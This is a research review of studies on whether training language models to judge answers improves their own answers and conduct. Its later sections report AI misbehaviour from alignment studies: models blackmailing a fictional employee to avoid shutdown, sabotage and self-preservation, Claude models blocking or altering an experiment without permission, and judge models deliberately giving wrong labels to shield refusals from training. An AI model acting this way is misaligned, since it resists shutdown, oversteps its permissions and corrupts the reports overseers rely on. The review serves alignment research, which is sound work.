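Chen and colleagues limited every response to 10,240 tokens, which may also have held back the models trained to answer. On AIME 2024, the 7B model trained to judge averaged 1,575 tokens per response, while the one trained to answer averaged 7,053, so some of its attempts were probably cut off. The comparison matched the number of training steps but not the computation, because each judging step required 1,024 judgements on top of the 1,024 answers that both methods sampled.

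Programming is the exception, because training Qwen3-4B only to judge programs made it slightly worse, on average, at writing them. Ruan and colleagues suggest that it became biased towards assessing code when it should have been writing it. Most of the fall in the average comes from one set of hard problems, where the score dropped from 20.9% to 17.6%. On LiveCodeBench, the model trained to judge scored 56.6%, which was 2.4 points above the untrained model and the same as the model trained to write programs.

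### Whether learning to answer improves judging

Chen and colleagues say that learning to judge improves a model's answers, but not the reverse. They tested this by having each model judge solutions written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The next table shows the percentage of those judgments that were correct, and Qwen-2.5-VL-7B's average on Wang and colleagues' two tests of judging.

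| Model | Before | Trained only to answer | Trained only to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | 62.0 | 57.2 | 68.1 |

Learning to answer left one model's verdicts unchanged and made two models' verdicts worse. At 7B, however, it improved verdicts on mathematics by 4.4 points, nearly as much as learning to judge did (5.0 points). The one-way pattern, in which learning to judge improves answers but learning to answer doesn't improve verdicts, may therefore hold only for small models, or for models that learn little from training to answer. In a later experiment, training Qwen3-8B to answer made it slightly better at judging its own solutions.

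### Combining judging with answering

Few developers would train a generator only on verdicts, so a more practical test is whether adding judging to ordinary training improves the model's answers. Duo and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B for 145 steps on judging and then 105 on answering, and compared it with a model trained for 250 steps on answering alone. When judging, the model read only the final write-up of a solution, not the long reasoning behind it. The lengths below are averages in tokens. The other subjects are science, coding, general knowledge, logic puzzles and following instructions.

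| Training | Mathematics | Length | Other subjects | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 22,600 | 74.5% | 9,100 |
| Answering only | 76.1% | 23,400 | 73.7% | 9,800 |
| Judging only | 75.9% | 22,400 | 77.8% | 8,500 |
| Both mixed together, then answering | 79.7% | 16,400 | 75.0% | 12,400 |
| Judging, then answering | 79.8% | 14,800 | 78.1% | 9,100 |

Duo and colleagues report that models that first learned to judge answers were 3.7 points more accurate in mathematics than models given ordinary training, and that their answers were 42% shorter. The 42% is the average of the percentage reductions on five tests, including a 71% reduction on a set of fairly easy problems. The average length across the five tests fell by 37%.

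In the published example, the task is to find the polar coordinates of the point (0, 3). The model with ordinary training finds the answer, (3, π/2), then considers whether the angle could be 3π/2, whether the radius could be negative and whether the answer should be in degrees. The model that first learned to judge finds the answer in a few lines and stops.

The order hardly mattered for mathematics, since mixing the two tasks in the first stage gave almost the same accuracy. On the other subjects, training on judging alone accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and mixing the two tasks eliminated most of it.

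The runs had equal numbers of steps, but training the judge took far more preparation. To find right and wrong solutions for the judge to read, the researchers had two models write 16 solutions to each of 113,000 problems, about 1.8 million in all. Ordinary training used about 512,000 answers over its 250 steps, if each batch had 256 problems.

Ruan and colleagues turned a fifth of their programming problems into judging tasks and kept the total amount of data the same. Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote the programs to be judged. Although larger, it solved fewer of these problems than Qwen3-4B did with its reasoning turned on, so the student was not learning from a stronger programmer. The researchers labeled a program correct if it passed more than 80% of its tests, so some labels were wrong.

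With this mixture, Qwen3-4B averaged 47.2%, compared with 45.7% when all the problems asked for programs. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 51.5% and 49.8%. The researchers selected the version of each model by its score on LiveCodeBench, one of the five scores in the average. Without that score, the gain changes from 1.5 to 1.2 points for the 4B model and from 1.7 to 1.9 points for the 8B model, so the selection doesn't explain the gains. The 4B model also scored 52.8% on four sets of logic questions, compared with 48.8% after ordinary training.

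More judging was not better. When half the problems were judging tasks, the 4B model's average fell back to 46.2%.

Chen and colleagues trained models in alternating phases of answering and judging. Compared with training on answering alone, this raised scores by 2.5 points for their 1.5B model, 0.9 for the 3B and 1.4 for the 7B. Training on judging first and then answering, as Duo and colleagues did, helped the two smaller models but not the 7B.

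Wang and colleagues got the best results with the reverse order. Their image model averaged 57.5% when it learned to answer and then to judge, 56.5% when it learned to judge first, and 55.5% when they mixed the two. Differences of a point or two between training runs could easily be chance, so these studies support including some judging more strongly than they support any particular schedule.

### Answering with a critic's feedback

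A generator can also benefit from critiques during training without learning to judge. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) first trained a better critic. They gave a reference solution to one copy of Qwen3-8B and had a second copy write critiques without it. They then trained the second copy to match the first copy's next-word predictions at each point in those critiques, and also rewarded it for correct verdicts. Because the second copy trained on its own critiques, it practised recovering from its own wording. Ordinary fine-tuning on the first copy's critiques doesn't provide that practice, and it gave no improvement.

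The researchers tested the critic on mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B solved at least once, but less than a fifth of the time. After up to 20 rounds of critique and revision, the generator solved 27.4% of them with the trained critic and 20.6% with an untrained one. On similarly hard science questions, it solved 42.4% with the trained critic and 11.4% with the untrained one.

Both better verdicts and better advice helped. In another test, the researchers supplied the true verdict each time and varied only the advice. An untrained critic's advice led to results 5.2 points higher than a bare statement that the solution appeared to be wrong, and the trained critic's advice added another 3.2 points.

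They then trained a generator in this loop, keeping the critic fixed. The generator answered, read the critic's feedback, revised, and earned a reward if its final answer was right. It had already stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning, but this training raised the accuracy of its first answers, written before any feedback, from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on problems the original Qwen3-8B had never solved. The same number of extra steps of ordinary training brought no improvement.

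Most of this gain was possible without the trained critic. Averaged over both sets of problems, accuracy on first answers rose from 23.7% to 31.2% with the trained critic's feedback and to 29.8% when the generator criticised its own answers. Training the generator to continue from the first half of a reference solution raised it to 29.1%.

All three methods may work by giving the generator more successes to learn from. If it solves a problem 2% of the time, 85% of groups of eight attempts will contain no successes, and these groups provide GRPO with no training signal. If feedback raises the success rate to 15%, only 27% of groups will contain no successes. A successful revision is also a worked solution to a problem the generator could rarely solve, and learning to produce it could improve later first attempts. This experiment therefore shows that criticism can improve training, but provides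 little evidence about the effect of learning to judge.

### Extra training and shorter answers

Learning to judge might help only because it is more reinforcement learning. Duo and colleagues cite earlier research in which models improved even when their rewards were spurious. The comparisons above rule out the simplest version of this explanation, that the gains come from extra training, because Duo and colleagues gave both methods the same number of steps and Ruan and colleagues gave them the same amount of data.

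Wang and colleagues tested whether the gain came from the habit of reasoning before answering. Their training included a small reward for reasoning first and putting the answer in a set format, so they trained another model on that reward alone. It averaged 54.0%, compared with 53.7% before training and 56.4% with the full reward, which suggests that the habit accounts for little of the gain. But this is a weak test of whether any reinforcement learning would have helped, because once a model always follows the format, every output earns the same reward and training stops changing the model. A stronger control would reward verdicts for matching shuffled labels, so that the model wrote as many judgements but learned nothing about which answers were right.

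Judging might instead teach a model to reason more concisely, with less wasted effort and fewer chances to make mistakes. Chen and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the 7B model trained to judge used about a quarter as many tokens as the one trained to answer. Duo and colleagues also found that words such as "but", "however" and "wait", which often mark a change of direction, became rarer during the answering stage, both in total and as a share of the text.

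Yet models can become more accurate without giving shorter answers. Duo and colleagues' model gained 1.9 points in mathematics after training only to judge, while its answers stayed almost as long as before. They became much shorter only after the model was then trained to answer. Ruan and colleagues' models, trained on a mixture of tasks, wrote better programs than models with ordinary training, even though they reasoned at greater length. A terser style therefore can't be the general reason that answers improve, though it can reduce the compute needed to produce them.

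### Noticing mistakes

A model that has learned to find errors in finished answers might also catch them while solving a problem. Chen and colleagues tested this with 1,545 problems. They took solutions by Qwen2.5-7B, had GPT-4.1 rewrite the opening steps to include mistakes, and asked an untrained model, a model trained to judge and a model trained to answer to continue from there. Compared with the untrained model, the one trained to judge reached the right answer considerably more often, and the one trained to answer did so only slightly more often.

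This is the most direct evidence that judging teaches models to detect errors. It would be stronger if the researchers had also compared the models on the same problems without the faulty openings. A model that is better at these problems might score higher by ignoring the opening and starting again, without detecting any error. Errors inserted by GPT-4.1 may also be easier to detect than a model's own.

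If the explanation is right, models trained to judge should also be good at choosing among their own answers. Wang and colleagues' model was good at this. It wrote 128 answers to each question, then compared them in pairs, eliminating one from each pair until one was left. Average accuracy over five tests rose from 54.9% for a single answer to 64.0%, compared with 58.3% for taking the most common answer and 59.4% for letting the untrained model choose.

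In a similar test, Ruan and colleagues had their model write 10 programs for each problem and 64 critiques of each program. Choosing the program with the most favourable critiques brought no improvement. They argue that the benefit of judging appears in the model's reasoning before it answers, not in later checks of the finished program.

*Critique Fine-Tuning* provides similar evidence. Its best model became much better at solving problems but did not become a reliable judge of its own work. When the model checked its own solutions and tried again if it found a fault, accuracy on MATH fell from 78.8% to 77.9%. On a question about how many pairs someone can make from four bowls and four glasses, it approved its wrong answer of 1 in one attempt and rejected its correct answer of 16 in another.

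### Practice at solving

The simplest way to judge a mathematical answer is to solve the problem and compare results. A model that judges this way practises solving problems, which is also the skill that tests of the model's own answers measure. When a correct calculation leads to the right verdict, training makes that calculation more likely.

Judging is an inefficient way to practice solving, however. Say the right answer is 52. A judge that reads "52" and calculates 50 will reject the answer and earn nothing. But if it reads "48" and calculates 50, it will reject the answer and earn the full reward despite its wrong calculation. When the answer it reads is wrong, the model can earn the reward with almost any calculation that gives a different result, whereas it has to solve the problem correctly to recognize a right answer. With half the answers wrong, rewarding the model's verdicts gives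 it less information about its solving than checking its own answers directly would. If practice is the whole explanation, it is surprising that training to judge did as well as training to answer, unless the training to answer was not very effective.

The differences between subjects fit the idea that judging gives a model practice in the skills it needs for answering. In mathematics, a judge and a solver may write nearly the same calculation. Judging answers about an image requires looking closely at the image, and Wang and colleagues credit part of their gain to better perception. Accuracy on their tests of perception and general questions about images rose from 57.4% to 60.7%, while the model trained only on format stayed at 57.4%. Judging a program mostly means tracing code that someone else has written, which is less like writing it, and programming is the one subject in which judging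 alone brought no overall gain.

When judging an answer doesn't require solving the problem, a model can learn to judge without learning to solve. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* tested Pythia-1B on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through every point in a network and back to the start. For each training network, the model saw two orderings of the points, only one of which was a valid route, and learned to score that one higher. It did so 99.3% of the time on new networks, but when asked to produce routes, it found no valid ones, even for the networks it had trained on.

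This result and the paper's proof that a model can learn to verify without learning to generate show that better judging does not always bring better answers. Both are consistent with the gains in mathematics. Pythia-1B wrote no reasoning before it scored an ordering, so it had no calculation to practise, and checking a route gives little help in finding one. The models that improved wrote out their reasoning, on problems where checking and solving overlap.

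The experiment changes both of these conditions at once, so it can't show which one prevents the transfer. Training a model to reason in words about proposed routes, with a reward for correct verdicts, would separate them. If the model still couldn't find routes, transfer would more likely depend on the overlap between checking and solving. The same question could be tested in mathematics by showing the judge the correct final answer during training. The judge could then reach most verdicts by comparing two numbers without solving the problem, so any improvement in its own answers would have to come from something other than practice at solving problems.

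## Whether judging conduct changes a model's own conduct

Learning to judge mathematics may improve a model's own answers because judging and solving use many of the same calculations. Conduct is a harder case because a model can recognise that an action is wrong and take it anyway. In one fictional test, a model with access to a company's email learns that an employee called Kyle is having an affair and is about to shut the model down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes a typical response from models that then threaten him. In it, the model concedes that using the affair "could be considered blackmail", then argues that it can't pursue its assigned goal once it has been shut down.

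The test comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, an earlier study with public code. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) describes the same gap, in which a model condemns an action as an observer and then takes that action as the agent. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the gap widens sharply when models act autonomously, even among models that score well on tests of moral judgement. Improving a model's judgement may therefore do little by itself to improve its conduct.

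### Critiques used to write better replies

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method in which Anthropic first used critiques to train good behaviour. In the paper's example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then ask the model to identify anything harmful in its reply, and it writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. When they ask it to rewrite the reply, it advises against hacking. The model repeats the critique and rewrite up to four times, each time following a principle drawn at random from a list of 16.

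The researchers then fine-tune a pretrained model on the original requests and the revised replies. The training examples don't include the critiques, so this model practises giving better replies but doesn't practise criticising bad ones.

The critiques may not have been necessary. When the researchers asked for revisions without critiques, small models' revisions were more harmful, but large models did about as well as they had with critiques. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, but its revisions were still generally less harmful than the original replies.

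A second stage works like RLHF, except that a separate model, not a person, judges which of two replies is less harmful. Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained only on revisions. But in this stage the assistant learns from the judge's scores and never practises judging.

### Demonstrations, reasons and advice

Kutasov and colleagues tested what kind of training reduces behaviour like the blackmail of Kyle. In three fictional settings, they gave Claude Sonnet 4 the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

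Researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios, each giving the model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They kept about 10,000 responses in which the model did not take the unethical option, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on them. Misbehaviour fell only to 15%, although the training scenarios closely resembled the tests.

For the next version, the researchers added instructions when generating the responses. The most effective set told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, to be open about what it was doing, and to leave final decisions to people. The resulting responses discussed the model's ethics and values more often. Training on them, with the instructions removed, reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

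The last dataset contains conversations where a person faces the dilemma and the model gives advice. In an example chosen at random, a security architect for a power grid is under pressure to let automated defences act faster. A person must approve any measure that could affect more than 10% of the network's capacity, and the architect asks whether to raise that limit to 20% or 25%. The model declines to choose a number. It asks what caused the blackout that led to the rule, and suggests reserving instant automatic action for measures that are easy to reverse and have little impact.

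| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, responses that avoid the unethical option | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, responses with fuller ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

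The advice dataset therefore matched a dataset 28 times its size that was built to resemble the tests. *Teaching Claude Why* says in its summary that advice reduced misbehaviour to zero, but its detailed results imply about 1%. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. That result matters more than the small differences at the bottom of the table, because training on scenarios like the tests can fix the tested behaviour and little else. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models.

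Training a model to give advice barely improved its conduct unless the advice was first rewritten to better fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. Claude drafted each reply in the dataset with instructions to follow the constitution. A new instance of Claude then read the conversation and the relevant part of the constitution, and rewrote the reply. Without this second step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time, compared with 22% originally. Nearly all of the benefit came from what the advice said rather than from someone else facing the dilemma.

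### Explaining a choice and evaluating one

None of these datasets trains a critic. In the test-like scenarios, the model makes its own choice and explains it. The advice comes closer to evaluation, because the model weighs someone else's options and points out weaknesses in that person's plan. But the person hasn't acted yet, so there is no finished conduct to judge, and training doesn't reward the model for a correct verdict. Claude evaluates finished replies only while preparing the data, much as in *Constitutional AI*, and the model is trained only on the rewritten versions.

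The drop from 15% to 3% doesn't isolate the effect of reasons either. A published response from the first dataset already includes reasons, such as that sabotage would compromise the model's integrity. The added instructions may also have changed the model's actions in the responses. In the matching example from the second dataset, the response includes a plan to document an unfair decision and object through proper channels. A cleaner test would remove the explanations from the second dataset and train another model on the actions alone.

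In a published transcript of the blackmail test, the model trained on advice considers five options, rejects blackmail as manipulative and accepts being decommissioned. This looks like the reasoning in the advice, but a single transcript can't show that the reasoning caused the decision.

The reasons given for a preference can affect what a model learns, even when the model evaluates nothing. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that explained the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, in different ways. The first copy's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the second copy's to a liking for American things. Both copies then trained on identical conversations about cheese, which were consistent with either value. Afterwards, the first copy preferred affordable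 art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions, so the documents had determined which value each copy learned.

The same method reduced misbehaviour in scenarios where a model faces replacement. Training on documents that explain principles about self-preservation, then on example conversations, cut the rate from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Training only on example conversations with written reasoning left the rate at 48% and 14%, respectively. With many more of these conversations, Qwen3-32B's rate fell close to zero without the documents, so a model can learn the reasons in more than one way.

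Li and colleagues also compared ways of expanding a list of five rules. Explaining the rules and adding detailed subrules both reduced misbehaviour. Explanations did more to stop models from reinterpreting a rule to excuse a harmful action. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such reinterpretation fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules. These results extend the evidence to another company's models, but the two projects share several researchers and use the same kind of test.

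### Training on bad critiques

More direct evidence about critiques comes from training models on harmful responses. Fine-tuning a model on bad behaviour in one narrow area can make it behave badly in many others, an effect called emergent misalignment. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied how this effect depends on the task. They created twelve sets of harmful responses, with 4,100 training examples each, covering advice, tutoring, critiques and summaries in medicine, finance and sports.

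In one example of bad advice, a user who feels well asks about stopping an antidepressant, and the model says they can simply stop. In an example of a bad critique, a post advises new investors to put all their money into clean energy. A user asks whether the post is sound, and the model praises its "strong, forward-looking thesis".

The table shows how often models gave harmful but coherent responses after training on one of these sets. Each figure is an average percentage across new requests for advice and critiques in medicine and finance. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the responses.

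| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 74.3 | 75.5 |
| Bad medical critiques | 72.6 | 76.5 |
| Bad financial advice | 84.7 | 70.0 |
| Bad financial critiques | 69.6 | 58.5 |

In medicine, training on bad critiques did about as much damage as training on bad advice. In finance, it did less damage, by 15.1 points for Llama and 11.5 for Qwen. Without this training, Llama gave harmful responses to 6.7% of similar requests about medicine and sports.

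These averages include the task the model trained on, so they overstate how far the behaviour spread. But even if every critique had been harmful, Qwen trained on bad finance critiques must have given harmful advice at least 17% of the time. In the other three cases, the minimum was between 39% and 53%. Training on bad judgements of other people's text therefore did affect the models' own recommendations.

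Across all twelve kinds of request, Qwen3-14B gave harmful responses 48.1% of the time after training on bad critiques, compared with 62.3% after bad advice, 71.4% after bad tutoring and 20.4% after bad summaries. Harmful behavior generally spread less to a different task than to a different subject. It spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both involve telling the user what to do.

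The models may have learned to endorse whatever is dangerous, or to act as a generally harmful assistant, rather than adopting a bad standard of judgement and then applying it to themselves. A critique that praises reckless investment advice is itself bad conduct, because the user may follow the advice. The earlier *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that training GPT-4o on bad advice about many subjects made it misbehave broadly, while training it on good advice about the same subjects did not. Askin and colleagues also tested only text responses, so their results don't show whether a model would take harmful actions with tools.

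Further training the harmful models on almost any of the twelve sets of good responses brought the rate close to zero, and the choice of task made little difference. Training on good critiques therefore seems able to undo the effects of training on bad advice. But these models had been safe before the harmful training, and returning a model to its earlier behaviour may be much easier than teaching it to behave well in situations where it never has.

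### Approving of good conduct without acting on it

Most of the evidence that judging conduct improves a model's own conduct comes from Anthropic, which tested its own models in scenarios it designed. Claude Sonnet 4 finished pretraining before the company published the blackmail scenario, so it could not have read about that test during pretraining, but it could still have recognised the situation as artificial. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover.

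In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models in a fictional AI company that was about to run an experiment the model had objected to. Five Claude models from Opus 4.5 onwards, all trained with the newer methods, never secretly sabotaged the experiment. But each of them blocked or altered it without permission, and told the team, in 2 to 13 of 20 runs. Models from other companies did this too, so Anthropic's training is unlikely to be the only cause. The researchers searched for scenarios that produced failures, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

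A model could also learn to describe approved behaviour without adopting it. Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on documents about the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and the difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. However, models that remembered the constitution better tended to blackmail less. They had generally trained on more documents, though, which could have improved memory and conduct separately.

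A model can deliberately judge conduct badly. Lynch and colleagues gave judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as a request to help with an experiment designed to distress AI models. The judges had to say whether Sonnet had followed the instruction, and the correct label was always "non-compliant". The researchers varied only what the prompt said about how the labels would be used.

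| Stated use of the labels | Claude Mythos Preview, wrong labels | Claude Opus 4.8, wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| "Non-compliant" discourages future refusals | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| "Compliant" discourages the opposite behaviour | 16.7% | 3.3% |

In some cases, the judge acknowledged the refusal in its written reasoning, then argued that the true label would train future models not to refuse. The judge's values had changed its verdict, which is the reverse of what training on judgements is meant to do. Judges from other companies gave wrong labels at most 14.4% of the time when told that the correct label would discourage refusals. But the researchers had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, so other judges might fail on transcripts about other values.

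A stricter definition, which counted even ethical refusals as non-compliant, reduced Mythos Preview's wrong labels from 85.6% to 6.7%. In another 75.6% of cases, it gave no valid label, mostly because it declined to choose one. When the researchers instead kept the looser definition and added an option to decline, most Claude judges used that option, but Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label 26.7% of the time.
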